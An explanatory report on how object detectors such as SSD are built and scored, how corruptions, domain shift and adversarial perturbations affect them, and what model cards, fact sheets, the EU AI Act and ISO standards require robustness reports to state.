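# Reporting how object detectors perform under domain shift and adversarial attack

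## How object detectors work, how they are scored and how their inputs change

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a box, a class label such as "car" or "dog", and a confidence score. Detectors find pedestrians for driver-assistance systems, polyps in medical images and intruders in security camera footage.

The accuracy that a maker publishes for a detector usually comes from test images much like its training images, with similar cameras, places and framing. This accuracy, called clean performance, is a poor guide to how the detector will do at night, through a dirty lens, in another country, or against someone trying to make it fail. Robustness usually means how much of the clean performance remains under such changes. Measuring it takes some knowledge of how a detector turns pixels into boxes and what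 the standard score measures.

### Inside a single-shot detector

The single-shot multibox detector (SSD) is old by the field's standards, but it is simple enough to follow from end to end and people still use it. Amazon SageMaker's built-in object detection uses SSD, according to AWS's *How Object Detection Works*. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) chose it for their study of attacks, *LipSSD*, partly because researchers often test robustness on it.

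*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design. Its smaller version, SSD300, first resizes every image to 300 × 300 pixels. This matters for robustness because a pedestrian 40 pixels tall in a frame 1,200 pixels high shrinks to 10 pixels.

The resized image goes through the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. A feature is a number that measures how strongly a pattern, such as an edge or a wheel-like curve, appears at a given place in the image. Liu and colleagues used VGG-16, a network already trained to classify whole photographs, and removed its final layers. The backbone accounts for about 80% of the network's running time. Developers often replace it with another (AWS offers ResNet-50 as an alternative), so a document must name the backbone as well as "SSD" to identify the model.

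Extra layers follow the backbone, each with a coarser grid of features than the last. SSD300 makes predictions from six of these grids, or feature maps, with 38 × 38, 19 × 19, 10 × 10, 5 × 5, 3 × 3 and 1 × 1 cells. It uses the fine grids to detect small objects, while the single cell of the last grid covers the whole picture.

SSD has a fixed set of default boxes at every cell, some square, some tall and some wide. There are four per cell on the finest grid and the two coarsest, and six per cell on the others, which gives 5,776 + 2,166 + 600 + 150 + 36 + 4 = 8,732 boxes. The network scores and adjusts the same 8,732 boxes for every image, rather than first searching the image for places where an object might be.

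For each default box, the network outputs a score for every class, including a "background" class for no object, and four offsets. Two offsets move the centre of the box by a fraction of its width and height, and the other two change its width and height on a logarithmic scale. If a default box is 60 pixels wide, a horizontal offset of 0.1 moves it 6 pixels to the right, and a width offset of 0.2 multiplies its width by e^0.2, or about 1.22, to give 73 pixels. With 20 classes plus background, the network outputs 25 numbers per box and about 218,000 per image. It produces them all in one pass, which is why the method is called "single shot".

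Nearly all of those boxes cover background, so Liu and colleagues first drop every box with a class score under 0.01. Many of the remaining boxes are near-copies, because neighbouring default boxes respond to the same object. To reduce this duplication, non-maximum suppression takes one class at a time, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next highest box that remains. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Liu and colleagues set the limit at an IoU of 0.45 and keep at most 200 boxes per image.

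How a detector is trained matters about as much as its architecture. Liu and colleagues trained on random crops of each photograph, with flips and colour distortions, and this more extensive sampling raised the score of one SSD300 from 65.5 to 74.3 on a standard benchmark. Two SSDs with identical layers can therefore perform quite differently, and there is no reason to expect them to do equally well on poor-quality images.

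### Other designs in use

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) presented the best-known two-stage detector. In the first stage, a small network slides over the backbone's feature map, rates nine reference boxes at each position for whether they contain an object, and adjusts them. The best 300 or so go on to the second stage, which uses the features inside each box to assign a class and adjust the box again. SSD has no second stage. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, it processed 59 images a second against 7 for Faster R-CNN, with about the same accuracy. They suspect that Faster R-CNN stayed competitive on small objects because it adjusts each box twice.

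Many detectors from 2025 and 2026 no longer use default boxes, and some no longer remove duplicates either. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe both routes to this change in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. One is DETR, a detector built on the transformer (the network type behind language models), which starts from a fixed set of "queries" and learns to match each real object to exactly one of them. The other is the YOLO family of one-stage detectors, whose latest version has an output branch that learns the same one-to-one matching. An attack that floods the duplicate-removal step cannot work on a model without that step, so test results for an SSD do not necessarily apply to it.

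Text-prompted detectors change the task by letting the user describe what to find. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta, takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and finds every instance in the picture. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the class list becomes a list of words, and the running time grows with each word. The prompt's wording is therefore one of the test settings. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) note in *RF-DETR* that such models do very well on common categories but, despite their broad vocabulary, often do poorly on classes and kinds of imagery that were rare in their training data.

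### From boxes to a score

Scoring starts from images in which people have drawn the correct boxes. A detection counts as a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object reaches some threshold, commonly 0.5. Otherwise it is a false positive. A real object without a matching detection is a false negative. There is no useful count of true negatives, because, as Padilla, Netto and da Silva (2020), in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, point out, any image contains an unlimited number of boxes that a detector rightly leaves out. That rules out the false-positive rates familiar from medical testing and leaves two quantities:

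precision = true positives / all detections

recall = true positives / all real objects

Precision and recall both depend on how confident a detection must be before it counts. A stricter cut-off usually gives higher precision but lower recall. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off across cut-offs for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs over all classes.

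In a small example, two photographs contain three cars, A, B and C, each filling a 100 × 100 pixel square. The detector returns four boxes of the same size. Box 1 is 10 pixels to the right of car A, so the two share 9,000 square pixels and together cover 11,000, which gives an IoU of 0.82. Box 2 is on empty pavement. Box 3 is 30 pixels too low on car B, with an IoU of 7,000/13,000, or 0.54. Box 4 is 30 pixels to the left of car A, also with an IoU of 0.54. Its IoU with box 1 is 0.43, below the duplicate-removal threshold of 0.45, so the detector keeps it. No box covers car C.

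| Box | Confidence | IoU with a car | Verdict at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 (A) | correct | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | false | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.54 (B) | correct | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.54 (A) | false, box 1 already has A | 2/4 | 2/3 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after smoothing replaces the precision at each recall level with the best precision at that level or any higher one. Here precision is 1 over the first third of the recall axis and 2/3 over the second third, and it counts as 0 over the last third, which the detector never reaches. So AP = 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9, or 0.56. With only one class, mAP is also 0.56.

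Some evaluation software instead samples the curve at eleven evenly spaced points, which gives 6/11, or 0.55. The gap between the two methods can be wider. In an example with 24 detections, Padilla and colleagues get 26.84% with the eleven-point method and 24.56% with the full area.

AP also covers confidence levels that nobody uses in practice. If the owner of this detector shows only boxes with a confidence above 0.75, the user sees boxes 1 and 2, which amount to one car out of three and one false alarm, but the AP is still 0.56. Published tests set the cut-off very low to capture the whole curve (0.01 for SSD), while Liu and colleagues used 0.6 for readable pictures. A drop in mAP on foggy images may therefore be larger or smaller than the drop a user would notice, and finding out which has to involve measuring precision and recall at the cut-off used in practice.

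### Why two mAP figures may not be comparable

The score in the example is mAP@50, because a box needed an IoU of 0.5. The main score for COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, is stricter. It is the average of the mAP at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Researchers write this as mAP@50:95, or often just "AP" or "mAP".

For the four boxes above, AP at the 0.50 threshold is 5/9. At the six thresholds from 0.55 to 0.80, only box 1 still qualifies, and AP is 1/3. At the last three, from 0.85 to 0.95, no box qualifies, and AP is 0. Averaging over all ten thresholds gives (5/9 + 6 × 1/3 + 3 × 0)/10, or 0.26, compared with 0.56 under the convention that uses only the 0.50 threshold.

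Nor is there an exchange rate between the two. On COCO, Liu and colleagues' SSD300 scored 41.2 at mAP@50 and 23.2 on the COCO average, a ratio of 0.56. RF-DETR, a transformer detector that its developers describe as the first real-time model above 60 on the COCO average, has 78.2 and 59.9 in a leaderboard table that *YOLO26* (2026) reproduces, a ratio of 0.77. Newer detectors draw tighter boxes and so lose less under the strict thresholds. (The 59.9 and the "above 60" refer to the same size of model, which gives an idea of how far two honest measurements can drift apart.)

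The choice of metric can determine whether a robustness report shows a loss at all. Suppose blur moves box 1 another 10 pixels to the right, so that its IoU with car A falls from 0.82 to 0.67. The mAP@50 does not change, but the COCO average drops from 0.26 to 0.16. Whether the blur did any harm depends on whether the application needs the car's exact edges or only needs to know that a car is there.

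The choice of test images matters at least as much. After training for each data set, SSD300 scored 74.3 mAP@50 on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes and generally larger objects, and 41.2 mAP@50 on COCO. Its mAP can therefore be correctly reported as 74.3, 41.2 or 23.2, and a buyer learns very little from any of these scores without knowing the data set and the IoU rule. COCO also reports separate scores by object size, which show SSD's known weakness on small objects most clearly. SSD300 scored 39.6 on large objects and 5.3 on small ones, those with an area under 32 × 32 pixels. Liu and colleagues explain that small objects may leave no trace in the coarser feature maps.

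Settings that seem minor can also change the scores. Robinson and colleagues re-measured a medium-sized YOLOv8 with a published COCO average of 50.2 and got 49.3. They attribute the gap to a different form of duplicate removal. When they halved the numerical precision, a common way to save time on small devices, the score fell to 47.3. The same conversion cut another detector, D-FINE, from 55.1 to 0.5 until they changed how they exported the model. YOLOv8's two-point loss from rounding alone is as large as some of the losses that robustness tests look for. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) gives a sensible rule, which is to compare two scores only if the images and the inference settings were identical. The rule applies fully to "before" and "after" scores for the same detector.

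### Three kinds of change to the input

A corruption is an image degradation that is not intended as an attack. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists the fifteen types, each at five levels of severity, that most later work follows. They include grainy noise from low light, blur from a moving camera, frost on the lens, fog, and blocky artefacts from JPEG compression. Software applies each corruption to existing test images, so the tester has a clean and a corrupted version of every image with the same correct boxes, and can attribute the difference in score to the corruption.

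Natural domain shift occurs when test images differ in origin from the training images, for example because they come from another city, camera make or season, or are drawings instead of photographs. Testing for it requires new images and labels, and many things change at once. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) criticizes existing tests for this reason and tries to isolate one factor, the object's surroundings. It places unaltered objects cut from COCO photographs against new backgrounds. All five detectors it tested, old and new, missed far more objects in these images.

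Corruptions and domain shifts differ partly in how the images are produced. Computer-generated fog added to images of a familiar street is a corruption, while photographs from a foggy harbour are a domain shift that includes fog. A detector can pass a test on the first and fail a test on the second because the harbour also contains unfamiliar objects, such as boats.

An adversarial perturbation is a change that somebody chooses in order to make the detector fail. In the simplest form the attacker adds a small number to each pixel value. Lébé and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search for the change δ that does the most damage within a limit:

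maximise L(D(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, D the detector, y the correct answer and L a measure of the damage. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and the bars stand for a norm, which measures the total size of a change. One of their examples uses a budget of 2 in the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 270,000 values of a 300 × 300 colour image, that budget allows a change of about 0.004 per value, or about one step on the usual 0–255 scale. Changes of about that size can make an ordinary SSD miss objects it had easily found. Other attackers put a printed patch or sticker in the scene instead of altering the image's pixels directly. An attack result means very little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

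These differences call for different statistics. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the formulas for a classifier f, which assigns a label to a whole image:

corruption robustness = average, over corruptions c as often as they occur, of P(f(c(x)) = y)

adversarial robustness = minimum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ < b, of P(f(x + δ) = y)

where b is the attacker's budget. For a detector, mAP or recall takes the place of the probability of a correct label. Weather does not choose its moment, so the average over expected conditions is the right summary for corruptions, and the same reasoning holds for natural shift. The phrase "as often as they occur" is the hard part. Benchmarks weight all fifteen corruptions equally, whereas a warehouse camera never meets snow and a harbour camera meets fog all winter.

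An attacker chooses when to act. Suppose a camera system finds 90% of people in clear weather and 40% in fog, with fog on one day in twenty. The average is 87.5%, which is a fair figure for planning, but a burglar can check the forecast and wait for fog, when the system finds only 40%. Averages over attacks mislead in the same way, so reports should give the worst result.

Testers cannot check every possible δ, so they run a search and record the most damaging change it finds. A better search might find something worse. The score under attack is therefore an upper bound on the detector's true worst-case score, and a weak attack makes a detector look more robust than it is.

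### The ways a detector can fail

A single score also hides the kind of failure, and users care about that a good deal. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolkit for diagnosing detectors, sort errors by two IoU cut-offs, 0.1 and 0.5. Four of their types matter most:

| Failure | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A real object has no usable detection | No match, and no wrong label or misplaced box to account for it |
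| Invented object | The detector reports an object on background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every real object |
| Wrong label | The box is good, the class is not | IoU of 0.5 or more with an object of another class |
| Misplaced box | The class is right, the box is poor | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of that class |

The remaining two errors are a box that is both mislabeled and misplaced, and a duplicate detection. A wrong label or a misplaced box often counts against a detector twice, because the detection is a false positive and the object stays unmatched.

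Bolya and colleagues measure how much each error type matters by correcting all errors of that type and recording how far AP rises. In the three-car example, deleting the box on the pavement raises AP from 0.56 to 0.67. Removing the missed car from the count instead raises it to 0.83. Deleting the duplicate does not change AP, because the duplicate ranks below every correct box. The error types are also useful when mAP is not available. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) counts errors by TIDE type because the models it tests give no confidence scores for their boxes.

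Which kind of error is worst depends on the application. Bolya and colleagues compare tumour detection with robotic grasping. A doctor can correct an inaccurate box as long as the detector has found the tumour, but a robot arm will grip an object badly if the box is slightly off. Arani, Gowda and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Real-Time Object Detection Networks Across Multiple Domains*, note that in medicine a missed finding does more harm than a false alarm, and that the networks with the best precision may not have the best recall.

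A change in the input can make one type of error much more common and another rarer. When Zlotnikov and colleagues put single objects against new natural backgrounds, misses rose by 90% to 227% depending on the detector, while detections of objects that weren't there became rarer. Faster R-CNN had the largest rise in misses but kept 89% of its clean AP by their measure, so someone relying on AP alone would have expected a mild problem. This contrast may partly reflect a low starting number of misses, since a detector that misses few objects on clean images can triple its misses and still find most objects.

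Attackers can choose which kind of failure to cause. Lébé and colleagues tested three types of attack known as vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling, which correspond to the first three rows of the table, and one that targets box positions. A detector may resist one type and fail against another, so a robustness figure needs to be reported with the attack's goal.

### What a robustness report is and who reads it

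A robustness report states how much worse a detector performs on changed inputs than on clean ones, and specifies the changes, metric and settings. It is usually part of a longer document, such as a model card or fact sheet, in which the maker describes the model's purpose, performance and limits. Developers use the report to decide what to fix, and a breakdown of errors by type and condition helps them most. Buyers want to know whether the tests covered the cameras, distances and weather at their own site. Validators, who check the maker's claims independently, need enough detail to repeat the tests and get the same numbers. Regulators look for untested conditions within the use that the maker claims for the product.

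## What documentation templates, laws and standards ask a report to say

Makers of detectors seldom have to design a robustness report from scratch. Many of the headings they use come from two 2018 proposals, model cards by a group mostly at Google and fact sheets by a group at IBM. The European Union will soon legally require answers to some of the same questions. The templates and the law differ in how much detail they give about the tests and in whether they cover attacks, but none of them sets a minimum score for detectors.

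### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Four of the record's nine sections are relevant to robustness.

A model card's section on factors lists whatever might change the model's performance. Mitchell and colleagues sort factors into groups (for people, characteristics such as age or skin type), instruments (the camera, its lens and settings) and environment (lighting, humidity). The maker lists the influences it can foresee under "relevant factors" and those it reports results for under "evaluation factors", and explains any difference. The difference is probably the most useful thing on the card, because it lists untested conditions. In Mitchell and colleagues' example card for a smile detector, the relevant factors include camera type, lens type, lighting and humidity,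 but the results cover only age and gender because no public set of smiling faces had labels for the rest.

The metrics section of a model card includes the decision threshold (the confidence cut-off) behind the published results and the reason for choosing it. A detector's mAP does not reflect this choice, so the card has to include it. Mitchell and colleagues say digital cards should ideally have a slider showing the results at other cut-offs.

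The maker states which images it used for evaluation, why it chose them, and how it prepared them. Preparation can make a model look better than it is. One of the proposal's examples is dropping every image without a face, which would remove many chances for a face detector to raise a false alarm. Mitchell and colleagues also want the test data to include difficult cases. For a model meant for a workplace whose staff are similar to one another, they suggest one test set that matches the staff and another with children, elderly people and outsiders.

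The last of the four sections, quantitative analyses, breaks the results down by each factor and then by combinations of factors. The combinations matter more than one might expect. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pedestrians, half of them large in the image and half small, with 800 in daylight and 200 at night. By day the detector finds 380 of the 400 large ones and 320 of the 400 small ones. At night it finds 85 of 100 large ones and 25 of 100 small ones. Recall is then 55% at night and 69% on small pedestrians, and neither figure prepares the reader for 25% on small pedestrians at night. (With only 100 pedestrians in that slice, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 17% to 34%. Mitchell and colleagues call for confidence intervals for this reason.)

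A model card has no field for adversarial attacks. Mitchell and colleagues mention adversarial testing only as a separate tool that could complement the card. They also concede that a card's accuracy depends on its maker's honesty, and that no standard format was likely to prevent misleading results in the near term.

### IBM's fact sheets

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) is modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states, based on its own tests, that a product meets a standard. Its first version was posted before model cards appeared. It covers the finished AI service, which may combine several models. Safety and security have separate headings, so domain shift and adversarial attack each get their own question.

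Under safety, the supplier states what performance to expect on data with a different distribution from the training data, and describes any tests. It also states how it monitors for a decline in performance over time and whether the service alerts users when their data differ from the training data. Under security, the supplier states whether it checked the service against adversarial attacks. If it did, it must describe the types of attack, the method and the results.

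Arnold and colleagues knew of no standard procedure for testing sensitivity to shifted data. They argued that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, since they can pick the ones that suit them, but without a standard, suppliers do choose. Under one of their rules, a supplier may add results to a fact sheet but never remove any, and a changed service gets a new version of the sheet. This would prevent a supplier from deleting an unfavorable attack result, but not from leaving it out in the first place.

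The full list of questions runs to several pages. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, reduced it to ten for IBM's Model Asset eXchange, a catalogue of open-source models, where the typical reader is a developer deciding whether to use a model. IBM filled in this template for an SSD, among other models. Four of its items concern robustness:

| Item in the ten-question template | What the maker supplies |
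|---|---|
| Performance metrics | Figures for accuracy, bias, robustness and domain shift |
| Test set | A description of the test data |
| Good circumstances | Inputs that work particularly well, within the expected uses |
| Poor circumstances | Inputs that work badly, "based on your experience" |

In this template, robustness mainly means resistance to attack, and domain shift is a separate entry. Both are listed next to accuracy as things to measure. For circumstances where performance is poor, however, the wording lets makers give their impressions. They can write "Performs poorly in low light" without testing in low light or defining it. The template also doesn't specify which attack, shifted images or metric to use, so two makers can fill in every line and still produce sheets that can't be compared.

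Richards and colleagues defend this looseness. After writing fact sheets for nearly two dozen models, they concluded that no single template suits every reader. They imagine a city that uses a detector to sort residents' photographs of graffiti, broken glass and open hydrants. An ethics board would want to know how well the detector works with poor lighting, busy scenes and odd angles, because residents are not trained photographers. It might also ask whether damage is harder to detect in crowded streets, since richer, emptier neighbourhoods would then get more repairs. A developer browsing a catalogue would probably not think to ask that, and a template written for developers does not include it.

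### A template changes when others reuse it

Sacramento County, California, has a form for companies that want to sell it AI systems, the *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, signed in March 2025. According to a footnote, IBM's fact sheets heavily influenced it. The form keeps IBM's headings "Optimal Conditions" and "Poor Conditions" and improves on them in places. Vendors have to describe the conditions under which they tested the system, the kinds of error it makes and the conditions that make those errors more likely. They also explain how the county can monitor performance after installation.

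The entry for domain shift is gone, however, and under "Robustness" the vendor now explains how the system handles outliers and whether corrections by human staff feed back into it. An outlier is one unusual input among many ordinary ones, whereas domain shift can affect every input at once, as when a camera moves to a new city, so that no single image stands out. A vendor could therefore truthfully answer that its software discards corrupted frames, even if its detector misses half the cyclists in the new city.

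The question no longer mentions attacks either, but the county's sample answer still does. The sample is adapted from an IBM fact sheet for an audio classifier. Under "Robustness", it reports that the classifier is not robust to an attack called HopSkipJump and includes a table of how large the changes to the sound had to be. It doesn't mention outliers, but a sentence about human corrections has been added at the end to fit the question's new wording. Vendors might therefore test for attacks if they follow the sample answer, but not if they follow only the question.

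The county had reasons to keep its form general, because it needs one form for chatbots, translation tools and cameras. But the people who fill in a "Robustness" section may understand the heading differently, so readers need to check what it meant in each document before comparing two of them.

### How completely makers fill in the templates

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, where a model's description page is called a "model card" whatever it contains. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a card for 67% of the models on the site. The median card had about 238 words, which is too short to break results down by condition in much detail.

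Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, searched 32,111 model cards from 2022 for the standard sections. They found a section on training in 74.3% of cards, on limitations in 17.4% and on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 39% of cards had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. The evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, which can hide systematic errors on part of it.

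Later surveys give figures that look contradictory at first:

- *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.
- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of 100 cards. Limitations came up often in those cards but rarely in any depth.
- *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) looked at machine-readable inventories of about 98,000 models and found an entry for technical limitations in 16.7%.

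Much of the spread comes from which models were sampled, since popular models have better cards. The 16.7% also partly reflects what automatic tools can extract, because the inventories contained no metrics for any model, although many cards do give them. Together, the results suggest that makers of well-known models now usually write something about limitations and that makers of other models mostly do not.

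In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) come closest to showing whether model cards contain the fields that matter for robustness. They started with the thousand most popular models on Hugging Face and kept only cards with at least 1,000 words of description, one per organisation. They sorted the contents of the remaining 48 cards into Mitchell and colleagues' template. Even among these unusually thorough cards, 45 had nothing under decision thresholds, 44 had no results for combinations of factors, and 27 did not state which factors the maker had tested.

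An empty field can mean that nobody did the test, or that somebody did it and left it off the card. Toma and colleagues' second experiment gives some evidence of which. They had a language model write new cards for the same 48 models from the files and papers that came with them. The number of cards without decision thresholds fell from 45 to 33, and the number without details of how the maker prepared the test data fell from 36 to 20. The number without results for combinations of factors fell only from 44 to 41. (A panel of language models found at least one error in 22 of the 48 new cards.) So thresholds and data preparation are often on record somewhere, and a maker could quickly add them to the card. Results for combinations of factors, such as small objects at night, mostly seem not to exist.

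These surveys cover models of every kind, including many language models, for which a confidence cut-off may mean little. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) checked 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the model card proposal. Some of the documents covered detectors. For 18 of the questions, fewer than half of the documents had the information. Only 32% described situations in which people should not use the model, and 45 of the documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points.

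Bhat and colleagues counted only whether information was present, but they noted that much of it was vague. Their main exception is NVIDIA's card for PeopleNet, a detector of people, bags and faces. The card gives the exact size of the input image, 960 × 544 pixels, and lists cases in which the detector may fail, such as objects smaller than 10 × 10 pixels, partly hidden objects and dark scenes. The pixel limit is the best of these three entries because a buyer who knows the camera and the distance can calculate whether a person will be large enough, but can't make a similar calculation from the word "dark".

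### Which detectors fall under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes reporting a legal duty rather than a voluntary choice for makers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A detector can enter that class in two ways. It may be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes robot-assisted surgery, remote biometric identification and safety components in transport infrastructure among its examples of high-risk uses.

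None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. This amendment entered into force six days before the original start date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It stresses that these dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are delayed further.

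The use decides the classification, and the same network can end up in any row of this table:

| What the detector does | Place in the Act | Do the robustness duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Closes a road tunnel when it finds a stopped vehicle | Annex III, critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| Finds people at a border for a public authority | Annex III, border control | From 2 December 2027 |
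| Finds polyps, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | From 2 August 2028 |
| Finds pedestrians for a car's emergency brake | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |
| Stops a factory robot when a person comes near | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |
| Alerts a shop owner to an intruder | Usually none | No |

The fourth and fifth rows cover products in Section B of Annex I. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to these products, and the articles on robustness do not, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The legislators left these products to their own sector's rules, which the Commission is supposed to bring into line with the Act over time. Cars were in Section B from the start. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Omnibus moved machinery there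 too, to avoid a possible overlap between the machinery regulation and the AI Act. Some summaries, including National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), still list machinery among the products with a 2028 deadline.

The Act may also require less of medical detectors. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product laws in Section A already give equal protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements there.

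The last row depends on whether the system identifies the people it detects. A detector that returns a box and the word "person" does not identify anyone. If the system also matches faces against a database from a distance, it becomes remote biometric identification and falls under Annex III.

Two exceptions matter for published models. The high-risk rules do not apply to a detector that is only shared under an open-source licence, but they do apply to a company that builds it into a high-risk system and sells that system. The rules also exempt a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for use by public authorities. Many SSDs now in service could therefore run for years without anyone being required to report on their robustness.

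### What the Act requires in writing

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings, which would cover a dirty lens or a failing sensor. It must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour. The provider (the Act's term for whoever sells the system under its own name) must take measures "where appropriate" against the poisoning of training data and against adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make the model err.

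Article 13 requires the customer's instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the customer can expect, the accuracy metrics, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. The requirement to list circumstances is the legal counterpart of IBM's question about poor circumstances, but it is stricter because it covers foreseeable circumstances as well as those the maker has experienced. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data, which for a detector could mean resolution, frame rate and lighting.

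Annex IV of the EU AI Act covers the technical documentation that the provider keeps for the authorities. This includes the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and dated, signed test reports. The provider also has to explain why its metrics suit the system. For a polyp detector, that would mean explaining why it uses mAP rather than recall. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that a simplified version of this documentation, once reserved for small firms, is now open to companies with up to about 750 employees.

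A buyer will therefore see the declared levels and the warnings but has no general right to the test reports behind them. Anyone who wants to repeat a test will have to ask for the details in the contract.

The Act sets no minimum mAP, list of corruptions or perturbation budget. A provider that discloses a steep loss of accuracy in fog has met its duty to disclose, but it may still have to show that this level of performance is appropriate for the detector's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation taken together. If a brochure shows the detector working at night, night use is part of the intended purpose, even if the small print specifies daylight. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which limits how far a narrow statement of purpose can protect them.

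Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the missing technical detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) found the draft Act very abstract and proposed four cards as a stopgap, covering the use case, the data, the model and its operation, with each entry traced to a legal or technical source. Three years later, the standards were still late, which was one of the official reasons for the postponement. Until they appear, a provider has to decide for itself which tests would satisfy Article 15, and older standards are the obvious place to look.

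### Technical standards for neural networks, cars and aircraft

ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods: statistical tests on data, trials in realistic conditions, and formal proofs. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers the formal proofs, in which the tester defines a range of inputs, such as every image within a given perturbation budget, and proves that the output stays within limits for all of them.

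Suppose a single artificial neuron computes a confidence score as the weighted sum of three pixel values, with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.01. The score can then move by at most 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.01, so a detection with a score of 0.62 is certain to stay above a cut-off of 0.60, and the tester can know this without trying any attacks. In a real network, the tester calculates such limits layer by layer. They usually get looser along the way, often until they prove nothing, and a detector's thousands of boxes and its duplicate removal make the proof harder still. A successful proof gives a guaranteed minimum, which no attack test can. ISO/IEC 24029 sets no numerical threshold and leaves the user to choose the range and the limits, so a report that cites the standard without stating them conveys very little.

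The central document for road vehicles is ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as is usually the case when a detector misses a pedestrian against a low sun. The low sun is a "triggering condition" in the standard's terms. Developers look for such conditions, test the known ones, and then drive or simulate enough to argue that few dangerous ones remain undiscovered. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks, which fall under a separate standard on vehicle cybersecurity.

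ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion, but the developer chooses the number and must justify it. That number determines how much testing is needed. For example, a developer that tolerates one hazardous miss per 10,000 hours needs about 30,000 hours of representative driving without such a miss to be 95% confident of meeting the target (the factor of three comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 3). ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to components that use machine learning, and covers training data and monitoring after release in more detail. It also requires the developer to set safety requirements and assemble evidence, and contains no universal pass mark for a detector.

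UN Regulation No. 152, on emergency braking, sets pass marks for whole cars. For each approach speed, it specifies the maximum speed at which a car may hit a pedestrian dummy. The result depends on the radar, brakes and tyres as well as the detector, so passing or failing doesn't show how good the detector is.

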